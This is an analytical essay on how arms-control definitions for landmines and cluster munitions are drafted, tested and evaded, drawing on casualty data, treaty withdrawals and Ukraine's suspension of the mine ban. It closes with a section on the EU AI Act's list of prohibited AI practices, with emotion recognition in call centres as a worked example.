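According to FCNL, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that "smart" mines failed about 150 times more often in the Gulf War than the Pentagon had reported. American forces scattered 117,634 mines in that war. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would have left about 12 behind, while a rate 150 times higher would have left roughly 1,800.

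The two sides may be counting different things. If a mine's timer fails and its battery then dies, the mine has not self-destructed, but it no longer works as a mine. The Pentagon can call it inert, but a deminer still has to treat it as live explosive. Even a few unexploded mines mean that somebody has to clear a field before a farmer can plough it. Testing conditions also matter, because a mine on a test range has not spent years in storage before falling from an aircraft onto sand. Ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates in non-persistent mines, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald.

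The definition of "persistent" does little to settle the disagreement, because it depends on which mechanisms a mine has, not how well they work. A mine whose timer and battery features both fail is still non-persistent under the policy. The 1996 protocol does set performance limits for anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance: no more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function after 120 days. These limits are far looser than the reliability the Pentagon claims. If the Pentagon's figures are right, it could adopt them as a binding standard with little difficulty, and the policy would then depend on how well the mines work.

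Better reliability would not answer the other objection, that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian in the hours or days before it expires. The self-destruct explosion is also dangerous.

### Shiraz and the XM204

In March 2026, Iranian media showed what they called explosive packages in a village near Shiraz. Four munitions experts told the Washington Post that these were BLU-91/B anti-tank mines from the Gator system, according to *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If they were right, and American aircraft dropped the mines, this was the first known American use of scatterable anti-tank mines since 1991. The U.S. military's Central Command declined to comment. Bellingcat found that the United States was the only participant in the war known to possess Gator, although The War Zone cites a source that also lists Israel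 as a user of Gator dispensers.

The images showed no anti-personnel mines, so the BLU-92/Bs may have been left out of the dispensers or may not have been photographed. Even without them, the anti-vehicle mines seem to have killed people who were not in vehicles. Iranian state television reported several deaths, and state media said some of the packages had exploded after people handled them, according to CBS News. The BLU-91/B has a magnetic fuze meant for vehicles, but Brian Castner of Amnesty International said moving the mine can sometimes set it off. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch said one could also explode on its timer beside someone who did not know it was there.

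If the reports are accurate, neither definition clearly bans the mine that caused these deaths. The persistence line permits the BLU-91/B because it destroys itself. The 1997 treaty might also have permitted it, because it is an anti-vehicle mine and a villager disturbed it on purpose without knowing what it was. The interim policy requires "effective advance warning" to civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and Human Rights Watch asked Hegseth whether American forces had given any.

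The XM204, the Army's newest mine, is an anti-vehicle munition that soldiers place on the ground. Its launcher sends out several submunitions on its own, and each uses sensors to detect a vehicle and fires a metal penetrator at it from above. *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) reports that the first unit received the mine in Europe on 4 December 2025, two days after Hegseth signed his memorandum. The Army presents the mine's self-destruct timers and "tamper-resistant features" as consistent with American policy on anti-personnel mines.

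The XM204 contains no anti-personnel mines, the part of Gator that the White House had called essential. Engineers had finished designing it before a memorandum loosened the policy. The unit that received it is based in Germany, whose government has said that the treaty prohibits anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off accidentally. If the XM204's tamper-resistant features work by exploding the munition, German officials would need to know how much movement sets it off.

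In July 2026 the Army was also testing an autonomous version of its older scattering system, the Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). A full load is 160 canisters of six mines each. With the M87A1 canister, all 960 mines are anti-vehicle mines, while with the original canister, 160 of them are anti-personnel mines. Both loads satisfy the persistence line, and neither that line nor the treaty's definition depends on whether a soldier or a machine lays the mines.

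## Technical tests in later weapons law: anti-vehicle mine talks and cluster munitions

In December 2000 the United States asked the other parties to the CCW to tighten the technical rules on landmines. Kaye and Solomon report that within a year this request had become a draft protocol with twelve sponsors, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The draft covered "mines other than anti-personnel mines", the diplomats' term for anti-vehicle mines, and avoided the dispute over what a mine is "designed" to do. GICHD's *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines*, the record of a 2015 conference, gives the draft's subjects as detectability (how easily deminers can find a mine) and active life (how long it can still explode), both of which engineers can measure.

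The existing rules on anti-vehicle mines were loose. Under the 1996 protocol, these mines need not be detectable. Only mines delivered from a distance need a mechanism that destroys or disables them, and then only "to the extent feasible". A hand-laid mine may stay live for decades. The ICRC counted 20 incidents in the 1990s in which an anti-vehicle mine led to a relief operation being cancelled. Where mined roads forced it to deliver aid by air, its costs rose 10 to 20 times.

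Negotiators could have copied the detectability standard for anti-personnel mines, which must already give a detector the same signal as 8 grams of iron. The humanitarian case was strong because most modern anti-vehicle mines are plastic. The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, told the 2015 meeting that Somaliland could have been free of mines by 2012, saving about $30 million, if the mines on its roads had had metal cases. The military case against a detectability rule seems weak. William Sowry, an Australian brigadier, told the same meeting that undetectable mines have limited value because armies usually breach minefields with machines. But *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), a paper by Article 36, a British group that studies weapons law, lists detectability among the questions the CCW's parties never settled. Article 36 also thought the 8-gram standard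 too weak for roads. HALO's teams found an average of one anti-vehicle mine per 26 kilometres on Angolan roads, which makes them much harder to search than a known minefield.

Some proposals on active life would have confined certain mines to marked or monitored areas while letting armies lay others elsewhere. A group of government experts, which met from 2001 to 2006, also discussed sensitive fuzes, for which the ICRC's seminar had already suggested the 150-kilogram minimum. According to Article 36, the proposals that would have best protected civilians met opposition on each of these subjects.

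### Who objected

Some of the resistance came from governments that wanted stricter law. The first American proposal would also have required anti-personnel mines to destroy and disable themselves more reliably. Norway and other parties to the mine treaty objected to anything that appeared inconsistent with a global ban. States that still used the mines disliked the higher standards too, and the idea was dropped. Mexico called for a ban on all mines, including anti-vehicle mines, but found no support.

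Other governments questioned whether the talks should happen. The CCW allows new protocols only on weapons that its existing protocols do not cover, and opponents argued that the 1996 protocol already covered mines. Most delegations replied that "covered" meant comprehensively governed. Russia submitted a paper arguing that armies needed common procedures to test self-destruct mechanisms in anti-personnel mines. The concern was reasonable, whatever Russia's motive, because a reliability figure means little if each army chooses its own test.

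The objections at the 2015 meeting were more openly about power. Some participants called the campaign an attempt to weaken certain states' armed forces, and blamed the casualties on armed groups and on states outside the 1996 protocol. They added that anti-vehicle mines are useful to some developing countries and that technical safeguards fail. Asked about the cost of such safeguards earlier in the meeting, the ordnance specialist Colin King had said that suitable electronics are now cheap and that armies can put new fuzes in old mines. He accepted that nobody can fully test these mechanisms under combat conditions.

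The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a protocol. DefenceTalk reported that the United States was still promoting the text in early November 2006. That month's review conference could not agree on detectability or active life. A group of states then declared that they would apply the draft's practices as national policy. States that had objected gave up nothing, and the declaration mostly bound governments that had little to change. The United States, for example, told the 2015 meeting that it used only detectable mines and that all its anti-vehicle mines had self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

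Exact tests may even have made agreement harder. In 1997, governments that disagreed about what "designed" meant could sign the same text and each keep its own reading. With a detectability standard, every defence ministry could tell which of its stockpiled mines it would lose.

Attempts to revive the talks made no further progress. The 2011 review conference asked for more work, and experts met in 2012, but the parties could not agree on what to do next. More than 50 states attended the 2015 meeting, but it was only informal.

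### Five conditions in the cluster munition treaty

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and then endanger people much as landmines do. Governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW, in talks where nobody had a veto, and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008.

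The treaty starts with a broad category: munitions "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions each weighing less than 20 kilograms". It exempts a few types outright, such as those that release smoke or flares. Article 2(2)(c), which Jenzen-Jones (2021), in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, reprints in full, also excludes a munition if it meets all of these conditions:

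- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out.

Under the clause, these characteristics are meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The first three conditions mainly address area effects, and the electronic features address duds. A maker does not have to show through testing that the weapon avoids either harm. A lawyer could argue that the stated purpose adds such a requirement, for instance if a weapon met all five conditions but left many duds. The nine-step test that Jenzen-Jones derives from the definition does not require such proof.

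Any single condition would let through weapons that the drafters wanted to ban. The XM1208, a new American artillery shell, carries nine bomblets, the most that the first condition allows. But each bomblet bursts in the air with 1,200 pieces of tungsten, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026), so it attacks an area rather than a single target. The number may be a coincidence, since the United States is not a party to the treaty and did not have to stay below ten. A rule that required only a self-destruct mechanism would have allowed the Israeli M85 bomblet. Its manufacturer advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 per cent, The Intercept reports, but researchers from Norwegian People's Aid found that about 10 per cent had failed to explode in Lebanon in 2006.

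### Four weapons against the conditions

SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell that releases two submunitions over a group of vehicles. Each descends by parachute, scanning the ground with radar and infrared sensors, and fires a metal slug down at a vehicle if it recognises one. If it finds no target, it destroys itself. BONUS, a Swedish and French shell, works similarly and carries two 6.5-kilogram submunitions.

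For comparison, the table includes a Russian and an American bomb with sensors of this kind, and an older shell without them. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 77 cluster munitions with 4,851 submunitions, or 63 each, that Germany kept for research and training. The weight in the last column assumes a shell as heavy as SMArt 155, about 47 kilograms.

| Condition | SMArt 155 | RBK-500 SPBE (Russia) | CBU-105 (United States) | Older shell |
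|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Yes: 2 | No: 15 | No: 40 | No: 63 |
| Each over 4 kg | Yes: 6–7 kg | Yes: 17.3 kg | No: 3.4 kg | No: under 1 kg |
| Each engages a single target | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electronic self-destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Yes | Probably, in later models | Yes | Generally no |
| Result | Outside the ban | Banned | Banned | Banned |

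The Russian bomb fails the test only because it carries too many submunitions, fifteen in all. Jenzen-Jones points out that an existing Russian rocket carries five submunitions of the same family and would be lawful, so three rockets could deliver the same load. If a party to the treaty replaced the bomb with the rockets because they are lawful, it would be splitting a banned product into permitted parts.

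The CBU-105 is another test of the definition. The bomb releases ten carriers, each of which releases four small warheads called Skeets. Its manufacturer, Textron, does not count the Skeets as submunitions. If only the carriers counted, the bomb would escape the ban, because each carrier weighs 29 kilograms and the basic definition has a 20-kilogram limit. But the treaty defines an explosive submunition as one that a munition releases and that works by detonating a charge, so the Skeets count whatever Textron calls them. A slightly heavier Skeet could still change the result. Jenzen-Jones notes that a single carrier with four Skeets of more than 4 kilograms each would be lawful, which means adding just over 600 grams to each Skeet. He describes this as a possibility and does not report that anyone has tried it.

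A larger gap comes from Article 1, which states, "This Convention does not apply to mines." The American Gator system scatters mines from the air much as a cluster bomb scatters bomblets. A Gator loaded only with anti-vehicle mines is outside this treaty and arguably outside the 1997 landmine treaty.

### Evasive or compliant?

SMArt 155 and BONUS predate the treaty, so they are not redesigns made to escape it. Work on BONUS began in the early 1980s and on SMArt 155 in 1989, and armies had both by the early 2000s. The drafters deliberately left room for some weapons of this type. Germany, France and Sweden, where companies make the two shells, are all parties, and the treaty's limits suit these shells better than the American and Russian bombs. That is a reason to suspect that industrial interests influenced the limits, but it does not show that the numbers are bad.

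The treaty changed what armies wanted to buy. According to EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!*, the ban on older cluster shells was one reason the German manufacturers planned to restart production of SMArt 155, which had stopped in 2004. In the model of gaming above, the weapon raised *a*, the value of complying honestly, because an army that gave up its cluster shells still had something to fire at tanks. The substitute was expensive, at $50,000 to $60,000 a round according to a 2002 American memorandum.

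Whether the substitution removes the harm depends partly on duds. Critics cited by Jenzen-Jones call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because neither has been shown to reduce area effects or the danger from duds. This is hard to accept for the limit on number. If a tenth of all submunitions failed, as with the M85 in Lebanon, a shell with 63 would leave about six duds, while a shell with two would leave one in every five firings. Jenzen-Jones thinks a limit on numbers could lead armies to fire many more shells to compensate, which would change the comparison. With SMArt 155, armies seem more likely to fire fewer. According to the trade publication EDR Magazine, the German army's artillery school estimated that destroying 18 enemy guns would take fewer than 150 of these shells, compared with more than 20,000 conventional rounds, though the estimate may overstate the shell's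 advantage. The critics have a better case on weight, since a heavy submunition is not obviously less likely to fail than a light one.

Germany and Switzerland fired 331 SMArt 155 rounds between 1999 and 2012, with a published dud rate below 0.6 per cent. If that rate counts individual submunitions, at most three out of 662 failed, and the sample is too small to rule out a true rate slightly above 1 per cent. Weapons also fail more often in war than on firing ranges. According to Jenzen-Jones, neither SMArt 155 nor BONUS had been used in combat by 2021. *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine*, from The Armourer's Bench, describes how SMArt 155 has since reached Ukraine. Bomb-disposal experts told Jenzen-Jones that unexploded Skeets from the CBU-105 were "orders of magnitude safer" than other submunitions, though he also found that the bomb's supposed "zero dud rate" was untrue.

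The conditions do not measure reliability. SADARM, an American shell with two submunitions, satisfies all five, yet the US Army stopped buying it around 2000, largely because of its cost and poor reliability. The United States tried limiting the dud rate directly. A 2008 policy required it to stop using, by the end of 2018, cluster munitions that leave more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, but the Pentagon dropped the requirement in 2017, according to The Monitor's *United States*. A dud rate measures the harm more directly than a list of components does, but outsiders usually have to trust the owner's tests for it, while they can count and weigh submunitions themselves.

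Article 36 also questioned whether a civilian vehicle's heat could trigger SMArt 155 or BONUS, which nobody had made clear. The newer BONUS also checks a target's shape with a laser, but Jenzen-Jones says older weapons of this type have only a limited ability to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. The treaty does not require them to make that distinction, since a bus is also a "single target object". On present evidence, these shells are compliant substitutes with respect to duds and probably cause less harm over a wide area, but the case that they spare civilian vehicles is much weaker.

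### The treaty since 2008

The ban has held among its members. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest monitoring report, finds no reports or allegations that any party has used cluster munitions since 2008. Forty-two parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, an average of 120 each. Most of the stock was therefore far above the limit of nine submunitions, and its owners could not have kept it by making small modifications.

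Lithuania left the treaty anyway, although it had never made, stockpiled or used cluster munitions and had been the lead co-sponsor of the first United Nations resolution supporting the treaty, in 2015. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and on 6 March 2025 it became the first state to withdraw. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's summary, its stated reasons included Russia's use of the weapons in Ukraine and a need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools". Lithuania also promised to adopt "advanced munitions" with self-destruct features. The treaty already allowed munitions that meet all five conditions, so Lithuania presumably wanted some with more or lighter submunitions. At least 47 states expressed regret or concern about the withdrawal. Lithuania later left the mine treaty as well.

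Vanuatu joined in September 2025, bringing the number of parties back to 112. But cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from 314 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). Attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, which are not parties, accounted for 946 of the 2025 casualties. Iran and Thailand have also used the weapons recently, and someone used them in Mali, a party, in May 2026. The parties held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) describes the treaty's new five-year action plan.

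The United States has moved further away from the treaty. In December 2025 it voted against the annual United Nations resolution for the first time, joining Russia. Its XM1208 shell also shows that the treaty has some influence, though limited, beyond its members. An Israeli company, IMI Systems, developed the shell as the M999. After Elbit Systems bought IMI, investors from countries in the treaty objected, and Elbit cancelled the M999 and promised to make no cluster weapons. But Israel had set up a state-owned company, Tomer, with no such restriction. In September 2025 Tomer won a $210 million American contract to produce the shell, and that November the US Army was looking for manufacturers able to make up to 30,000 a year, according to Military Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025).

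In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Handicap International reports that private companies from Türkiye, the United States and Bulgaria would handle the delivery. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which forbids members from transferring cluster munitions or helping anyone else do so.

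## Improvised mines, suspension and withdrawal from the mine ban

Homemade mines killed or injured 2,077 people in 2024, more than any other type of mine or unexploded weapon, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Armed groups in Colombia, Myanmar, Yemen and elsewhere build them. Deminers and governments often call them improvised explosive devices (IEDs), and some states were unsure whether the mine ban covered them.

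The term "IED" has no agreed definition. People use it for suicide vests, homemade rockets, remotely detonated roadside bombs and buried charges that explode when someone steps on them. The 1996 protocol mentions IEDs only as devices set off by hand, by remote control or after a delay. A government that recorded a buried pressure-plate charge as an IED might therefore not report or clear it as a mine, even if nobody was trying to evade the treaty.

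The ICRC's *Views and recommendations on improvised explosive devices* (2019) argues that many of these devices are anti-personnel mines. The treaty's definition depends on how a mine is set off and what it does to a person, not on who made it. A mine must be a "munition", which military dictionaries define as any complete device charged with explosives. A homemade device is complete once it has all the parts it needs to work. The ICRC takes "designed" to refer to a weapon's normal functioning, which is broader than its manufacture. It also says that the treaty's negotiators rejected a proposal to name improvised devices because they thought the definition already covered them.

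On this view, whether a charge counts as an anti-personnel mine depends on its trigger. A charge with a tripwire or pressure plate counts if a person would normally set it off, while the same charge on a command wire does not. The ICRC reports that about 10 kilograms, the weight of a young child, is often enough to set off an improvised pressure plate. Its staff have found such mines in the doorways of houses, in schools and in water plants.

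The treaty's parties had already accepted, in the final reports of their 2017 and 2018 meetings, that the definition "makes no distinction" between manufactured and improvised mines, and that affected states must clear and report both. Interpreting the definition by how a device works, regardless of its label or origin, widened the category that states apply in practice.

The same parties never agreed about tilt rods and tripwires on anti-vehicle mines. Agreeing on improvised mines was easier, partly because the design test and the function test usually give the same result. Someone who buries a pressure plate in a doorway intends a person to step on it, so France and Britain could agree without giving up their reading of "designed". Nor did any defence ministry have to give up a weapon it wanted to keep. The two tests give different results when a group buries a plate in a road to destroy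 an army truck and a child can also set it off. The ICRC's "normal functioning" test would probably cover that device, but the sentence the parties adopted concerns only how a mine is made.

Agreement did create duties for governments. A state must clear improvised mines on its territory within ten years or request an extension, report where they are, warn people about them, and make producing and using them a crime. These duties apply even if the state's enemies laid the mines. The ICBL found that at least 25 parties are known or believed to have improvised mines on their territory, but Benin, Cameroon, the Central African Republic and Mali had no current clearance deadline. More than 50 parties lacked suitable national laws. The armed groups that lay most of these mines are not parties to the treaty, so widening the category does little to stop them.

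### Stockpiles, producers and users

The ban's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. Ninety-four parties have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Only Greece and Ukraine still have stocks they were obliged to destroy, Greece by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010. Another 62 parties keep some mines for training, as the treaty allows.

No party to the mine ban appeared on the ICBL's 2025 list of twelve producers, although social media posts suggested that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making mines. India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be making or developing them. The other eight countries on the list had not promised to stop for good.

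Myanmar has used anti-personnel mines every year since the ICBL's first report in 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, and Iran and North Korea have laid mines along their borders. Armed groups used them in thirteen countries, ten of which belong to the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports mostly the same users a year later.

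In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying new PMN-2 mines along their border. Thailand used the treaty's procedure for requesting an explanation, which no party had formally invoked by 2010. Cambodia answered that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. It did not argue that the PMN-2 falls outside the treaty's definition. A British mine expert thought the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. ABC News reported that the evidence of new use there points to "unconfirmed actors". A better-drafted definition could not have resolved the dispute, which is about who laid the mines and when.

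### What caused the casualties

Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the mine-clearance charity MAG. It adds that 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 people whose fate is unknown.

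These accounts of *Landmine Monitor 2026* do not break down the casualties by device type, but the previous year's edition gives figures for the two types that matter most to the ban.

| Cause of casualties in 2024 | Killed or injured | Share | Inside the treaty's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised mines | 2,077 | 33% | Yes, if designed for a person to set off |
| Factory-made anti-personnel mines | 1,540 | 25% | Yes |
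| Everything else | 2,662 | 42% | Mostly not |
| Total | 6,279 | 100% | |

"Everything else" includes anti-vehicle mines, cluster bomblets and other unexploded weapons. If anti-vehicle mines caused about as many casualties in 2024 as in the 2017 and 2018 counts given earlier, they accounted for about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. Most of those victims were probably in vehicles, so sensitive fuzes and anti-handling devices, the disputed part of the definition, probably caused no more than a few per cent of all casualties. This estimate is rough because the casualty records have gaps. Some of the improvised mines may also have been meant for vehicles.

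Much more of the harm occurred in countries that had never joined. Myanmar, with 1,891, and Syria, with 1,602, had half the world's casualties in 2025. In Syria, many civilians returned to mined land after the Assad government fell. In Myanmar, casualties rose from 545 in 2022 to 2,029 in 2024, and anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of the 2024 total, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar records world’s highest landmine casualties as conflict intensifies, says Landmine Monitor*. If most of those mines came from factories, Myanmar would account for most of the 1,540 casualties in the table's second row, a figure that had tripled since 2020.

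These totals are minimums and depend heavily on who is counting. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) listed only 745 casualties for Myanmar, from a single United Nations source, while the final figure, compiled from several sources, was two and a half times as high. For Nigeria, the preliminary count was 296 and the government reported 577, but the government's figure is higher partly because a third of the incidents behind it were air strikes or artillery fire. A year-to-year change of 10 per cent may partly reflect better or worse reporting.

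### Five withdrawals

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced the same plan two weeks later. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat, but leaving would let it prepare for changes "in a more versatile way".

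The armed forces of three of these countries had recently held a different view.

| State | Earlier military view | Gave notice | Left the treaty | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | December 2024: "currently no need" to leave | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Latvia | January 2024: should not leave | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Lithuania | None reported | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Will produce them |
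| Finland | 2022: not a "critical and necessary capability" | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, from 2028 |
| Poland | None reported | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Nearly 15 million |

Latvia's commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, had given practical reasons against landmines. He said they were only "a small reinforcing element" of a barrier, did little against mechanised infantry, and would take too many people to watch around the clock. The ministers did not answer these points in their statement. They cited the threat and the value of keeping options open, but those reasons don't settle whether an army needs mines now. Finland reviewed the decision but did not publish the review.

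Teknisk Ukeblad takes the Polish and Finnish figures from Norwegian People's Aid. If both countries carry out their plans, they will acquire almost 16 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's parties have destroyed.

At least 22 parties, the group of African states and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, expressed concern about the withdrawals. Guterres said they risked weakening the protection of civilians and two decades of shared rules. The ICRC's president warned that there is no such thing as a safe mine, and Norwegian People's Aid argued that anti-personnel mines have very little use in modern warfare. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the five states that withdrew to rejoin and praised Lebanon for joining despite grave threats to its security, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Now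 that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined and the five have left, the treaty has 162 parties.

### Ukraine's claim to suspend

A state at war cannot leave the treaty until the war ends. Ukraine, which had been fighting Russia's full-scale invasion since 2022, told the United Nations on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. It intends the suspension to last until the war ends.

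The explanatory note to Ukraine's suspension law relies on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Russia, Britain and the United States had promised in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum not to use force against Ukraine. Ukraine says it relied on that promise when it signed the mine ban, and that Russia's invasion removed the basis for its consent.

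The ICBL objects that the treaty forbids mines under any circumstances and allows no reservations. The treaty was written for wars, so war is hardly an unforeseeable change, even if Ukraine did not expect this one. The ICBL also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention stops states from using the "fundamental change" rule during armed conflict. That seems to overstate the article, which says only that the Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities, and so leaves Ukraine's claim open. The mine ban's exit clause provides a stronger objection. It holds a state at war to the treaty until the war ends, which would be pointless if the state could suspend the treaty in the meantime.

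Ukraine's compliance with the mine ban had weakened before it sought a legal justification. It never finished destroying its Soviet-era stock, and it is still investigating reports that its forces fired PFM-1 anti-personnel mines in and around Izium in 2022. In November and December 2024 the United States announced that it was sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines. A United Nations report describes signs of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped from drones, though the scale is unclear. Ukraine said in June 2024 that it was complying with the treaty, and it made a similar statement a year later. It has never argued in this dispute that the mines fall outside the treaty's definition.

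The exit clause may also have encouraged the five withdrawals. Because a state cannot leave during a war, one that expects to need mines in a future war has to leave at least six months before it starts. Finland left without facing an immediate threat. Ukraine was still a party when it decided it needed mines, and by then it could not lawfully withdraw.

### Did the definition fail?

On the present evidence, the ban does not seem to have failed at its definition. If it had, most of the remaining harm should come from mines just outside the category, and states that wanted anti-personnel mines should be buying lawful substitutes that do the same job. Instead, improvised mines and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused more than half of the casualties in 2024. Finland and Poland left the treaty so that they could have anti-personnel mines. They did not look for an anti-vehicle mine with a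 sensitive fuze, although four or five governments had argued for years that the treaty allowed such mines. In the model of gaming above, they valued the forbidden feature too much to accept a redesign without it.

The withdrawals fit a loss of support for the ban in countries near Russia better than a failure of its definition, which held up fairly well. Support had looked solid. In December 2024 a record 173 states voted for the annual UN resolution backing the treaty, and all five states that later withdrew had regularly voted for it. In October 2024 Finland joined the other Nordic countries in reaffirming its commitment, less than six months before announcing it would leave. Such votes and statements are easy to make, so they were a poor guide to what a government would do once it felt threatened. But the loss of support was regional, and other states have continued to join the treaty.

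Even on the second reading, the definition is partly at fault, because it left anti-vehicle mines lawful, and those still kill civilians and close roads. The second reading also explains little about Myanmar or Syria, where support for the ban never existed.

A looser definition might not have kept the five states in the mine ban. The most obvious change, the exemption for self-destructing mines that the United States wanted in 1997, would have given them some of the flexibility they asked for. But Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty even though that treaty exempts some self-destructing weapons. Estonia's and Latvia's commanders had also been content with the mine ban's existing definition shortly before their governments changed course, so its wording probably did not drive the decision to withdraw.

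A broad national security exception, like the one a single state proposed in Oslo, would have been more likely to keep the five withdrawing states in the mine ban. If it had also covered stockpiling, all five could have remained parties, and Poland could still have ordered its 15 million mines.

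## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dated 4 February, explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each prohibition. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

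A company that breaks Article 5 risks the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, which helps anyone whose product is close to a prohibition's boundary.

The original list has eight entries, each with words that limit its reach.

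| Practice | What limits the prohibition |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | It must cause, or be likely to cause, "significant harm" |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour | The score must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | "Solely" from profiling or personality traits |
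| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | The scraping must be "untargeted" |
| Inferring emotions | Only at work and in education |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Only to infer listed traits, such as race or religion |
| Identifying people remotely in public for law enforcement | Only in "real-time" |

### Banning a use instead of an object

The mine treaty bans an object, so a state breaks it merely by storing mines, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act bans selling or using software for particular purposes. An employer may not use voice-analysis software to detect anger in staff, but may use it on customers. Police may not normally run live facial recognition in the street, but a company may sell them the system because that prohibition covers only use.

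Relabelling is less effective against a ban on a use. An employer who uses software to infer workers' emotions is liable whatever the software is called, even if the supplier's contract forbids that use. But a use is harder to inspect than an object, because there is no stockpile to count. The difference between legal and illegal software may be a setting that outsiders cannot see, as with the override in the American Spider munition.

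The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency, or a company working for one, may run live facial recognition. If the police then use the same system against ordinary crime, the Act applies. The Act also does not cover developers' laboratory experiments with manipulative techniques before a product is put on the market. Elsewhere the Act sets a numerical threshold for the computing power used to train a model, but Article 5 defines the prohibited practices almost entirely in words.

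### Emotion recognition in a call centre

Article 5 forbids AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons. The science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a weak position to object. The European Commission interprets the elements of the ban as follows:

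- Emotions include intentions, and calling an emotion an "attitude" makes no difference. Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count.
- The system must use biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour. Faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythms qualify, but the content of written text does not.
- Workplaces include job interviews, vehicles and online meetings. Education covers every level, including admissions tests.
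- The medical exception covers therapeutic use of certified medical devices. The safety exception protects life and health but not property.

Suppose a company sells software that listens to call-centre agents and sends their supervisors an anger score for each agent. The Commission gives a nearly identical example and says the ban covers it. The table shows how several changes to the product would affect its legal status.

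| What the software does | On the Commission's reading | Does the harm to agents remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores agents' anger from their voices | Banned | Yes |
| Scores agents' anger from their chat messages | Outside | Mostly |
| Scores customers' anger from their voices | Outside | Only if managers use it to judge agents |
| Detects agents' fatigue | Outside | Partly |
| Detects agents' stress to prevent burnout | Banned | Yes |
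| Scores agents' anger for training only | Outside, if it cannot affect their jobs | Little, if the employer keeps its word |

Analysing text instead of voice is probably the easiest way to avoid the ban. The supervisor still gets an anger score, and the agent is no better able to object to it. If the software also measured how the agent types, the ban would apply again. The guidelines do not discuss software that transcribes a call and then scores the transcript. Its maker could argue that words alone are not biometric data, though a regulator could reply that the system has to process the voice to get the words.

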